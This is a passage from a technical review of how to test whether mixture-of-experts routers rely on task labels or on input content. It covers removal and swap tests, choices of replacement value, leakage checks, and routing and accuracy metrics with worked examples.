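Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, also train the router and experts together, with clustered inputs and linear experts. Their proof requires widely separated clusters and, for m equally common clusters, on the order of m log m experts. The router's starting points are random draws from the data, so the extra experts ensure that every cluster gets one. With ten equally common clusters, it takes about 29 draws on average to include every cluster. The proof also requires better-than-random starting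 values for the experts, but in simulations random values worked nearly as well.

None of these models receives a task label, so the proofs show that a router can find clusters from content, but not that it will when a label is available. Their assumptions also favour content. Kawata and colleagues assume large cluster means, which by the squared-length rule would outweigh a label of size 1 in the first step. Candocia and colleagues' training objective rewards the model for describing where the inputs lie as well as for predicting the output, which would encourage their router to learn the clusters even with a label. An ordinary router learns only from output errors and any balancing penalty.

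### The predicted form of collapse

If we replace $e(t)$ with zeros, the table no longer affects the scores, which become $W_x\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) + b$. If $W_x$ is near zero, every input gets approximately the weights softmax(b). With three experts and b = (0.5, 0, −0.5), these are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and a top-1 router sends every input to expert 1. Besides a fall in accuracy, the formula therefore predicts the same routing distribution for all tasks, which is what Gan and Lei found for their baseline.

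When the label is removed, the choice of expert may have little to do with the tasks. Suppose the table gives the two experts scores of (4, 0) for task A and (0, 4) for task B, with no bias. Changing the table to (3, 0) and (−1, 4) and the bias to (1, 0) leaves every training score the same. But without the label, the first router's scores tie, while the second router sends everything to expert 1. Unequal task frequencies can also affect the bias. If 70% of the examples come from task A, the initial gradient of the bias is 0.2 in favour of A's expert.

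The same collapse can occur in Gan and Lei's formula, even though its router has no bias. Content vectors usually have a nonzero average, and $W_x$ times that average adds the same amount to an expert's score for every input. If the differences between inputs are small compared with this shared part, the routes are again the same for all tasks.

A router can also depend heavily on its label without collapsing when the label is removed. In the two-task example, the content weight ends up near 0.3 and there is no bias, so without the label the router chooses an expert by the sign of $x$. It is right 62% of the time, the best any router could do with that feature. But if the biases differed by 1, a single expert would receive more than 99.8% of the inputs from each task.

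## Removing the identity signal

A router that has only memorised a table of task labels should send every task to the same experts once the label is removed. But an unfamiliar replacement for the label can have the same effect, and a router can avoid it by inferring the task's identity from another source. A removal test therefore needs more than one run without the label.

### The procedure

For blind inference, Gan and Lei replace the task ID with nothing or with a vector of zeros. A fuller version of the test has seven steps:

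1. List every route by which the task's identity can reach the router. Some are explicit, such as a task vector, a gate chosen by label or a prefix in the prompt. Others come with the data, such as padding or typical brightness.
2. Fix the trained weights, and switch off anything else that could change between runs, such as dropout, random noise in the router or continuing adjustments to load-balancing biases.
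3. Run a set of test inputs with their correct labels. For each one, record the experts' scores, the selected experts and the model's output.
4. Remove the label from every explicit route.
5. Run the same inputs again in the same batches, and compare the two records input by input.
6. Repeat with other replacements for the label and with controls, including a second run with the correct labels and a model trained without labels.
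7. Repeat the whole test on several copies of the model trained from different random starting points (seeds).

The second run with correct labels shows how much the records vary when the labels stay the same, and the model trained without labels helps to show what happens by chance. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) painted a coloured square that identified the task onto every training image for a robot policy, and trained another policy without squares as a control. Given an unreadable instruction, the policy trained with squares completed the task that matched the square in 7 to 8% of trials. The control completed the same task in 3 to 6%, so much of the apparent effect of the square may have been chance.

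Expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 2 in one copy may have the same role as expert 5 in another. Comparisons across seeds should therefore check whether each copy keeps its own division of labour.

Step 4 also needs a check that the label has been removed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain models by removing features, counts a feature as removed only if its original value no longer affects the result. So after removing the label, the experimenter can change the stored label from task A to task B and run the same input again. If the routes or the output differ, the label still reaches the model somewhere, perhaps through code that selects an output layer.

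Some models, such as Mod-Squad, also pass the label to the experts. In these models, removing the label everywhere could lower accuracy even if the routing stayed the same, so the experimenter should also try blanking only the router's copy. If the model has a separate gate for each task, the experimenter can instead pass each input through every task's gate and check whether the gates select different experts.

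### What to put in the label's place

A router built to receive a task vector needs some numbers in that position, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose again that there are two tasks and two experts. The label $t$ is 3 for task A and 1 for task B, and a content feature $x$ is 1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the experts' scores is

$$z = w_x x + w_t t + b$$

The router chooses expert 1, the correct expert for task A, when $z$ is positive, and expert 2 when $z$ is negative. The table gives $z$ for an input from task A in three routers.

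| Label supplied | Mostly content ($w_x=3$, $w_t=2$, $b=-4$) | Mostly label ($w_x=1$, $w_t=4$, $b=-8$) | Label only ($w_x=0$, $w_t=5$, $b=-10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($t=3$) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero ($t=0$) | −1 | −7 | −10 |
| Average ($t=2$) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Task B's ($t=1$) | 1 | −3 | −5 |

With correct labels, the three routers are indistinguishable. With zeros in place of the labels, all three send both tasks to expert 2, even the router that relies mostly on content. This happens because each router's bias offsets the average contribution of the labels, and using zeros removes that contribution but not the bias. Using the average label instead restores the balance, so the first two routers choose correctly for both tasks, while the label-only router has a tie. Using task B's label then distinguishes the first two routers.

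A zero vector is the easiest replacement. It is also the right one for predicting how a system will behave if it sends zeros whenever a label is missing, because a failure there matters whatever its cause. But it provides only weak evidence of what the router has learned unless the model received zeros in training.

A trained "unknown" token avoids this problem. During training, the token replaces the real label on some examples (task dropout), so the model learns to treat it as a missing label. Training should hide every task's label equally often, because a token that mostly replaced task A's labels would itself become a sign of task A. Adding the token later by training the whole model further would change the router under test.

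Using the average of all label vectors requires no training. For a router that is a single matrix, this average gives each expert the mean of its entries in the label table. Each task should count equally in the average. If 70% of the examples came from task A and the average were weighted accordingly, $t$ would be 2.4, and the mostly-label router would send task B's inputs to expert 1 with a $z$ of 0.6. In designs like that of Liang and colleagues, where a small network first processes the one-hot label, averaging before that network can give a different result from averaging after it.

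Drawing a random label for each input uses only vectors that the model was trained on, but some of the labels will be correct by chance. With three equally common tasks, each with its own expert, a router that uses only the label will still choose the correct expert a third of the time.

### The swap test

A swap test gives the router a deliberately wrong label and records whether it chooses the expert that suits the content, the expert that suits the label, or neither. Xie and Alanwar's experiments with robot policies are a good model. They kept the starting scene fixed, gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene, and recorded which task, if any, it completed. On one set of tasks, a policy completed the instructed task in 28% of the swapped trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A simple count of successes would have hidden the difference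 between the last two outcomes.

The test works only if the router normally sends the two tasks to different experts. Swapping the task labels of handwritten digits and Japanese characters, for example, reveals little if a good router would send both to the same expert anyway. The experimenter should also swap labels in both directions, because a router might send every input whose label conflicts with its content to expert 2. If expert 2 normally handles task B, this router would seem to follow the label when task A's content carries task B's label, and the content when task B's content carries task A's label.

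The result shows which cue the router follows when the two conflict, but it may still be able to use the other cue alone. For example, the mostly-label router in the table follows the wrong label, but it routes correctly by content when the label is neutral.

### False alarms from unfamiliar inputs

The mostly-content router's failure with zeros is a false alarm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the input resemble a different one or may conflict with the rest of the input. A removal test is meant to measure deletion.

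To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the constant $a$ in place of the original value, and $L$ measures the difference. A constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any of them. If another uninformative replacement gives a larger $L$, the excess must come from spoofing.

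Li and Janson applied the method to internal components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a value from a random other input, and 33.0% as much as using the average. Most of the damage from zeros was therefore due to spoofing. The proportions may differ for task labels, but the search is easy to adapt, since it only requires training one new label vector with everything else frozen. The experimenter should train that vector on data that the final test doesn't use.

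*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes the distortion that such replacements cause in image recognition, which it calls missingness bias. When the researchers blacked out small patches of photographs, a standard convolutional network began to predict unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when they started with the least relevant patches, so losing useful information was probably not the main cause. A vision transformer can process an image with some tokens missing, and dropping the patches' tokens instead of blacking the patches out largely avoided the bias. An experimenter can likewise drop a label that has its own token.

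Dropping tokens isn't always the best way to remove information from text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input of text classifiers, with ten seeds for each model. The two best methods were substituting a mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words. In one comparison, replacing words with zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. In another, cutting the words out reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. When they included inputs with removed words in training, accuracy on such inputs rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between methods almost disappeared.

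They also explain why the result for an untrained replacement is hard to interpret. A model can't have learned how to respond to a token that was absent from training, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Gan and Lei trained their own model with a zero vector in place of the label on 10% of examples, but they describe no such training for the baseline, so unfamiliarity with the zero vector may have contributed to the baseline's collapse.

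Correcting the scores can help diagnose a false alarm. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by how much the predicted class frequencies shift, and reduce it by fitting a linear transformation to the frozen model's outputs. On medical benchmarks, this was competitive with remedies that need more computation, and sometimes better. For a router, adding one adjustable number to each expert's score may be enough. In the example, adding 4 to $z$ repairs the mostly-content router's response to zeros. A full linear transformation would be less suitable for diagnosis, because it could learn a new routing rule from traces of content that the original router hardly used.

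Random and swapped labels make the input unfamiliar in a different way, because each part is familiar but the combination isn't. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values creates records of pregnant men, about whom the model has learned nothing. In their simulations with two strongly correlated features, shuffling exaggerated the importance of those features in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models. A single-matrix router's scores are linear in its input, so this problem may affect the experts and later layers more than the router.

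*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffling to plausible combinations. This can't help when the input fully identifies the task. For example, the only plausible task label for a picture of a shoe is the correct one, "clothing", so restricted shuffling would never change it.

### Retraining without labels

Training a new model without labels avoids unfamiliar inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a fixed value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way averaged 63.53% over five runs. Most of the useful information was still available, but the original classifier could not use it in that form.

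However, the retrained model is a different model, so it shows what a router can learn from content, not what the original router learned. If the label-only router in the example were retrained without labels, it could become a perfect content router. Gan and Lei trained their baseline with and without task IDs, and its accuracy was 95.14% with them and 93.92% without. In that setting, the images were sufficient for nearly the same accuracy.

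Retraining can also hide reliance on the label if the data contain a substitute for it. Hooker and colleagues note that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

### False passes from remaining signals

The original router can also use such a substitute, in which case its routing stays the same after the label is removed only because another identity signal remains. In Nandakumar and colleagues' construction, for example, deleting a separate task ID would change nothing, because the template alone determines the route. An experimenter can check for this by rewording the prompts, using the same wording for several tasks or exchanging templates between tasks. If the template also contains the task instructions, the experimenter must first decide whether it counts as content.

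Padding can identify a task if typical input lengths differ between tasks and the model pads all inputs to the same length. Matching the lengths across tasks or excluding padding from every calculation removes this signal. As a check, adding padding to an input should not change its route.

Normalising each task with its own statistics can reveal the task's identity in the input. For example, the code might subtract the task's average brightness and divide by its standard deviation. A black pixel with value 0 then becomes −0.5 in task A, where these statistics are 0.1 and 0.2, and −1 in task B, where both are 0.3. Any pixel that is black in every image now identifies the task perfectly. Using the same statistics for all tasks removes this cue, as does normalising each input separately. A model trained with per-task statistics may need retraining before this check because it hasn't seen inputs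 normalised in the new way.

Single-task batches can also reveal the task in models that compute averages over the batch, because those averages then depend on the task. Batches can also affect routing when experts have a fixed capacity, because whether an expert is full depends on the other inputs in the batch. The experimenter should run the same inputs in single-task batches, in mixed batches and one at a time, and check that each input's route stays the same.

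Image statistics are harder to remove, as a dispute about three large collections of web images shows. A neural network could tell which collection an image came from with 84.7% accuracy. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while people managed 45.4%. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) added noise, changed colours, and blurred or shrank the images to test whether low-level traces explained the networks' accuracy. Accuracy was still 78.4% at 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32, and the paper concluded that such traces were not the main factor.

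In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The collections differ in their original image sizes, and resizing everything to a common size leaves faint traces that survive blurring and added noise. Networks could use these traces to identify the source even of artificial patterns with no meaningful content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the real images using features from a model trained to be insensitive to such traces, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. Those features may miss some real differences in content, but the artificial images show that resizing alone can reveal the source. Blurring the inputs or adding noise is therefore not a reliable way to remove a dataset's identity.

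A more direct check is to give one task's inputs the suspected cue from another. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) did this with detectors of AI-generated images. Compressing generated images made the detectors more likely to classify them as natural, but this might have been because compression destroyed signs of generation. The paper therefore compressed natural images that had never been compressed, which contained no such signs. Even light compression raised the detectors' accuracy on these images to 94.8%, so compression itself was affecting their decisions. The equivalent for a router is to give task A's images the size, compression or brightness of task B's and see whether the router sends them to task B's experts.

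### Recovering the task with a small classifier

An experimenter may miss some cues, so it is useful to train a small classifier to predict the task from whatever remains after removal. If its accuracy on new data is close to chance, it has found no usable identity signal, although a more powerful classifier might. If its accuracy is high, the next step is to find out which information it is using. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) does this by training classifiers on versions of the images that contain only part of the original information, such as depth maps, which keep the spatial layout but discard texture. For a router test, one could train the classifier on image borders, padding lengths or average brightness alone.

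High classifier accuracy alone does not prove that the router uses a shortcut. A classifier can distinguish clothing from digits by their shapes, which a content router should also use. A flexible classifier may also learn arbitrary associations of its own. As a safeguard, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) mentions comparing the classifier's performance with its performance on a control task.

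An irrelevant cue may be present in the input or the model's internal vectors without affecting the routes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information can be left over from earlier processing and never used again. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such a case in a vision transformer trained to count objects. In its final layers, a simple classifier could read the count from the tokens for individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. The same replacement did change the answer in the middle layers, although the classifier was less accurate there. The experiment used simple artificial images, but its method, activation patching, would also work on a router. The experimenter would copy the internal values that carry a suspected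 cue from a task B input into the run for a task A input and check whether the route changes.

Similarly, if a classifier can predict the task from the routes, that doesn't show whether the router uses relevant content, a template or a task label. Avinash argues that if tasks produce different distributions of internal vectors, their routing distributions will differ too, though this requires differences that affect the router's scores. Any of the three could produce such differences.

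### Interpreting the results together

In the table below, routing "holds" if it stays as good as the content allows, which may be worse than with labels when the tasks overlap. The conclusions assume that results agree across seeds and that the leakage checks found no other identity signal. If the checks found one, "content" includes that signal until a separate swap test rules it out.

| Label removed | Labels swapped | Retrained without labels | Conclusion |
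|---|---|---|---|
| Routing holds | Follows content | Works well | The router uses content, and a wrong label does little harm. |
| Routing holds | Follows label | Works well | The router can use content, but the label overrides it. It can cope with missing labels but not with wrong ones. |
| Routing holds | Follows content | Works poorly | The router uses content, but it may have needed labels during training to learn how. |
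| Routing fails | Follows label | Works well | The router relies on the label although content would have been enough. This is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. |
| Routing fails | Follows label | Works poorly | The router relies on the label, perhaps because the content doesn't identify the right expert or because training without labels failed to find a way to use it. |
| Routing fails | Follows content | Works well | The failure is probably a false alarm caused by the replacement value. Repeat the removal with the average label or the best constant. |
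| Routing fails | Follows neither | Either | The router may need label and content together, or the swapped pairs may be too unfamiliar. The tests don't settle which cue it uses. |

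## Measuring changes in routing and in accuracy

To judge how removing the task label affects routing, an experimenter runs the same test inputs with correct labels and without labels, and records the routes each time. Some measures compare the routes in the two runs, while others show whether the router still routes different tasks differently without labels. A router can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Neither kind shows whether a changed route makes the answer worse, so the experimenter also has to measure accuracy.

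### Comparing the blind run with the labelled run

The simplest measure is per-input agreement, the share of inputs for which the router picks the same expert in both runs. If the router picks several experts per input, the experimenter can measure how much the two sets overlap. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the k selected experts that changed. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either set. If two sets of eight experts have six in common, the overlap is 75% and the Jaccard similarity is 60%.

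A second measure compares routing distributions, the shares of a task's inputs that go to each expert. Let $p$ be a task's distribution in the labelled run, $q$ its distribution in the blind run and $m$ the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(p) + H(q)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no experts in common. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, *RA-MoE* (2026) adds a tiny constant to every share before computing it.

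Comparing routing distributions can miss changes in individual routes. Suppose a task's inputs are split evenly between two experts, and removing the label sends each half to the other expert. The divergence between the distributions before and after is 0, but the agreement is also 0 because every input changed experts.

The experimenter must also choose between counting the selected experts and averaging the router's weights. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged the weights over each text, because counts gave sharper and more variable distributions. But weights can shift without changing which experts run, so a report should state which measure it uses.

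Comparing layers also requires adjusting the divergence, because routers in later layers often concentrate their weight on fewer experts, which changes how large the divergence can be. *RA-MoE* divides the divergence by the difference between the maximum possible entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions, so the result always lies between 0 and 1.

### Comparing the tasks with one another

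High agreement is no use if the labelled router didn't distinguish the tasks in the first place. If both runs send every input to expert 1, for instance, agreement is 100%. The mutual information between expert $E$ and task $T$ detects this problem:

$$I(E;T) = \sum_{t,e} p(t,e)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,e)}{p(t)\,p(e)} = H(E) - H(E \mid T)$$

The mutual information between the task and the chosen expert measures how many bits of information the choice of expert gives about the task. It is zero if all tasks have the same routing distribution, and with three tasks and three experts it can't exceed $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. For two equally common tasks, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their routing distributions.

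The maximum $I(E;T)$ is not always the right target. A router that sends both digits and Japanese characters to one expert and clothing to another has an $I(E;T)$ of only 0.92 bits, yet this is the kind of grouping Gan and Lei hoped for.

A value of zero also does not always mean that the router ignores content. A router might send images with mostly vertical strokes to one expert and images with mostly horizontal strokes to another. If both kinds are equally common in every task, the task cannot be inferred from the expert, even though content determines every route. The experimenter can distinguish this case from collapse by checking whether routes vary systematically with content within each task.

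Another measure is the correlation between two tasks' routing distributions. Gan and Lei reported a Pearson correlation of about 1.0 for their collapsed baseline. But correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a task that sends 90%, 5% and 5% of its inputs to three experts correlates perfectly with one that sends 40%, 30% and 30%. Correlation is also undefined if a task uses all experts equally, so it is best reported with the distributions themselves.

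Some measures of specialisation use one task's routing at a time. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each subject area's routing distribution is from uniform. A router that sent everything to one expert would get the highest possible score on this measure. *DBES* also measures isolation, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one area's routing and the others'. The same router would have an isolation of zero.

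Mittal and colleagues separate collapse from specialisation in their experiments with known rules. Their measures assume R equally common rules and R experts. Collapse-Worst looks only at the least-used expert:

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is expert m's share of the total routing weight. It is 0 if the load is even and 1 if some expert is never used. A companion measure, Collapse-Avg, takes account of underuse across all the experts. For specialisation, their alignment score lists the routing distributions in a matrix, with one row per rule, and finds the distance to the nearest matrix that gives every rule its own expert. A lower score is better. Random routing has little collapse but poor alignment, so the two kinds of measure complement each other.

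These scores suit Mittal and colleagues' data, where each rule should have its own expert, but they would penalise a sensible grouping of related tasks. For example, with three experts available, the digits-and-characters router above leaves one unused, so it gets the worst possible Collapse-Worst score of 1.

Mittal and colleagues' adaptation score tests whether experts' loads follow changes in how common the tasks are. It sorts the loads and the task frequencies by size before comparing them, so the score on a single mix of tasks can be misleading. For example, a router that always sends 10%, 60% and 30% of inputs to its three experts gets a perfect score if the tasks make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. Mittal and colleagues average the score over many mixes, which reveals when a router's loads are fixed.

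### A worked example

Suppose a model has three equally common tasks and three experts. With labels, the router sends 90% of each task's inputs to that task's own expert and 5% to each of the others. The experts are used equally overall, so $H(E)$ is 1.58 bits. Within each task the entropy is 0.57 bits, which leaves $I(E;T)$ = 1.02 bits.

Now consider three possible results of blind inference:

- Router A sends 10% of every task's inputs to expert 1, 60% to expert 2 and 30% to expert 3.
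- Router B sends 80% of each task's inputs to its own expert and 10% to each of the others.
- Router C keeps the 90/5/5 pattern but exchanges the experts, so that task 1 mostly uses expert 2, task 2 uses expert 3 and task 3 uses expert 1.

The routing distributions alone limit per-input agreement to the ranges in the table but don't determine its exact value. The alignment scores are scaled to equal the share of inputs not sent to their task's expert under the best one-to-one matching of tasks to experts.

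| Measure | With labels | Router A | Router B | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelled run | 100% | 23–43% | 70–90% | 0–15% |
| Average JS divergence from labelled run | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| $I(E;T)$, in bits | 1.02 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Correlation between tasks | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Collapse-Worst | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

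Router A no longer distinguishes the tasks. Its divergence averages 0.32, but it is 0.53 for task 1 and only 0.10 for task 2, whose own expert happens to receive most inputs. An experimenter who tested only task 2 might conclude that the routing was mostly unchanged.

Router B has lost about a third of its mutual information, but most inputs still reach the same expert. Of the three, it comes closest to passing the test.

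Router C shows why mutual information isn't enough. It separates the tasks as well as the labelled router does, with the same correlation, collapse and alignment scores, but it sends most inputs to an expert trained on another task. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* similarly found that keeping the proportions of a mixture did not prevent errors when they were assigned to the wrong task experts.

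This exchange doesn't change the alignment score, because the score allows tasks to be matched to experts in any order. Rematching is appropriate for comparing separately trained models, but in a removal test the experts stay the same, so the experimenter shouldn't rematch them.

### Baselines for chance and for untrained routers

Even a router that ignores the task will usually show some mutual information in a finite sample, because chance differences between tasks look like specialisation. For $n$ independently routed inputs, K tasks and N experts, the average excess is approximately

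$$\frac{(K-1)(N-1)}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With three tasks, three experts and 300 inputs, that is about 0.01 bits, which hardly matters in the worked example. With four tasks, 64 experts and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.14 bits, which could matter a great deal because real values can be small. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports mutual information of 0.0473 between expert choice and three kinds of task in a standard language model, rising to 0.0630 with its own training method.

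The experimenter can measure the excess with a permutation baseline, which means shuffling the task names among the inputs, recomputing the mutual information, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If no shuffled value reaches the original value, the p-value is 1/1,001. Tokens from the same text tend to have related routes, so the shuffle should keep each text's tokens together.

*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) used this test on a small English-German model. It measured how much the router's weights revealed about three linguistic categories of token. In the layer with the strongest effect, the mutual information was 0.1148, while the shuffled values averaged 0.0003.

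A router frozen at its untrained values scored 0.0274, about a quarter of the trained router's score. Even random router weights can send different kinds of input to different experts, because the inputs differ. The permutation baseline shows that routes and categories are related, and the untrained router helps show how much of that relationship came from learning, so a removal test should include both.

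Gopinath and colleagues also checked whether the routes revealed the category only because they revealed the language. They computed the mutual information separately for each language and averaged the results. This average, the conditional mutual information, remained above zero. An experimenter can treat a suspected identity signal such as padding length in the same way, by comparing tasks only among inputs of equal length. This isn't possible if each task has its own length.

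In models trained on a mix of the two languages from the start, the routes revealed more about English categories with one training seed and more about German categories with the other. A pattern in a single trained model may therefore depend on its random starting point.

Agreement and similarity also need baselines. If the blind router chose experts at random in fixed proportions, its expected agreement with the labelled run would be the product of the two runs' shares for each expert, summed over all experts. In the worked example, this chance agreement is 1/3 for all three routers, so router B is far above chance and router C is well below it. If both runs instead sent 80% of all inputs to one expert and 10% to each of the others, chance agreement would be 66%. For top-k routers, the baseline depends on k. For example, two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 share one expert on average.

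Avinash added a load-balancing baseline to a study of routing in OLMoE. The baseline simulates uniform random selection with the same number of expert activations in each layer. Under such a router, every task uses all the experts about equally, so tasks look similar even though the routes have nothing to do with their content. High similarity between tasks can therefore result from balanced loads. Avinash's other baseline shuffles the expert assignments within each layer, which destroys any structure in the routes but keeps the number of active experts the same.

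### From routing to accuracy

A route matters only if another expert would have given a different answer. Let r be the share of inputs that reach the right expert, a_right the accuracy on those inputs and a_wrong the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a_{\text{right}} + (1-r) \cdot a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when routing is lost completely, because the fall equals the change in r times the gap between the right expert's accuracy and a wrong one's. Suppose the right expert is correct 95% of the time and a wrong one 90%. If removing the label reduces r from 1 to 1/3, the rate for random choice among three experts, accuracy falls by only 3.3 points, from 95% to 91.7%.

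The next table applies the formula to the worked example, treating each task's own expert as the right one. It keeps a_right at 95% and compares two values of a_wrong.

| Run | r | Accuracy if a_wrong = 90% | Accuracy if a_wrong = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| Router A | 33% | 91.7% | 51.7% |
| Router B | 80% | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| Router C | 5% | 90.3% | 33.3% |

When the experts are similar, even router C loses only about four points of accuracy, so a small fall in accuracy is not evidence that the routing stayed the same. When the experts are very different, router C's accuracy falls by more than half, although its mutual information is the same as with labels.

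The formula is exact if the experimenter measures both accuracies on the inputs that took each kind of route. It is less reliable for predicting what happens after the identity signal is removed, because the newly misrouted inputs may be harder than average. The formula also treats all wrong experts alike. Forcing each input through each expert in turn and recording the answers is more reliable. This may take too much compute for large models, and replacing the router's choices with random ones is a quicker check. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls the resulting change in performance "routing criticality". It found that layers with shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses, could be robust to random routing.

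In a study of merged models, Wang and colleagues define a routing failure as loss that the model can recover by following other routes while all its other parameters stay fixed. This definition can be used to separate accuracy lost through routing from accuracy lost for other reasons, such as experts that also relied on the label. In a removal test, the experimenter would run the model without labels but make it follow the routes from the labelled run. If accuracy is 95% with labels, 85% without them and 93% with the old routes restored, restoring the routes recovers 8 of the 10 lost points.

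Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMoE after deliberately scrambling the router's scores. Restoring the original routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy after they scrambled four layers and 26.6 to 32.8 points after they scrambled all 16. Scrambling a single layer did not consistently reduce accuracy.

Both runs use the same inputs, so the experimenter should count how many answers change in each direction. If 50 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and 17 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.9. That interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test inputs, and variation between training seeds may be larger.

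### Evidence on how much routes matter

In trained models, routing statistics are often poor indicators of which experts matter. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four such statistics in three language models: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average routing weight when selected, and the typical size and variability of its output. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then separately the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal worsened the model's prediction.

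If a statistic identified important experts, removing the expert it ranked highest should have done more damage than removing others. None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a reliable effect after correction for multiple tests. The weight the router gave an expert for the particular token did predict that expert's importance, but only in OLMoE's last layer. Each test used 200 positions, so small effects could have gone undetected.

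Redundancy explains much of this result. In the tested OLMoE layers from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by no more than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431 nats, but the median increase was below 0.02, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase. All three models have many small experts, so the result may not apply to models with a few large ones.

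Wang and colleagues found that different routes can also produce similar outputs. They merged the weights of specialised models and compared each merged model's routes with those of the originals. Between 26.5% and 54.3% of the expert sets had changed. The experts that entered a set produced very different outputs from those that left it, with average cosine similarities below 0.1 even for the closest pairs. But the weighted sums of all the selected experts' outputs had average similarities of 0.90 to 0.98.

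The size of a routing change also poorly predicted its harm. Jensen-Shannon divergence was no better than chance at predicting whether restoring an original route would help (AUC 0.47 to 0.52). Restoring the routes throughout a task did not reliably improve accuracy either. Low agreement in a removal test therefore shows that the router responded to the missing label, but not that the response did any harm.

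Some models gain little from having separate experts. In one of Nandakumar and colleagues' experiments with ten synthetic tasks, a model with a single expert was 88.8% accurate, while models with nine experts were 88.1% to 90.1% accurate, depending on the training loss. When separate experts add so little, even random routing might barely reduce accuracy.

In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) tested whether repairing a collapsed router would improve accuracy. Their seven-expert model recognises emotions from text, speech and motion capture. For each input, they converted the entropy of the router's weights into an effective number of experts, which is the number of equally weighted experts that would have the same entropy. Weights of 90%, 5% and 5%, for example, count as 1.48 experts.

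This number alone doesn't establish collapse, because a router that confidently sends each task to a different expert also uses only about one expert per input. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) found that a router can use few experts per input but many across the dataset. But Hussamuddin and Fayyaz also counted which expert had the largest weight for each input, and in their most extreme run, two experts accounted for 99.1% of the test inputs.

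Letting the text, speech and motion streams exchange information before routing raised the effective number of experts from 1.88 to 3.25. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The most collapsed run was the most accurate of the three original runs whose routing could be measured. However, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from −4.7 to +7.3 points, so a useful gain is still possible. The new design also changed the experts' inputs, so it did not isolate the effect of routing.

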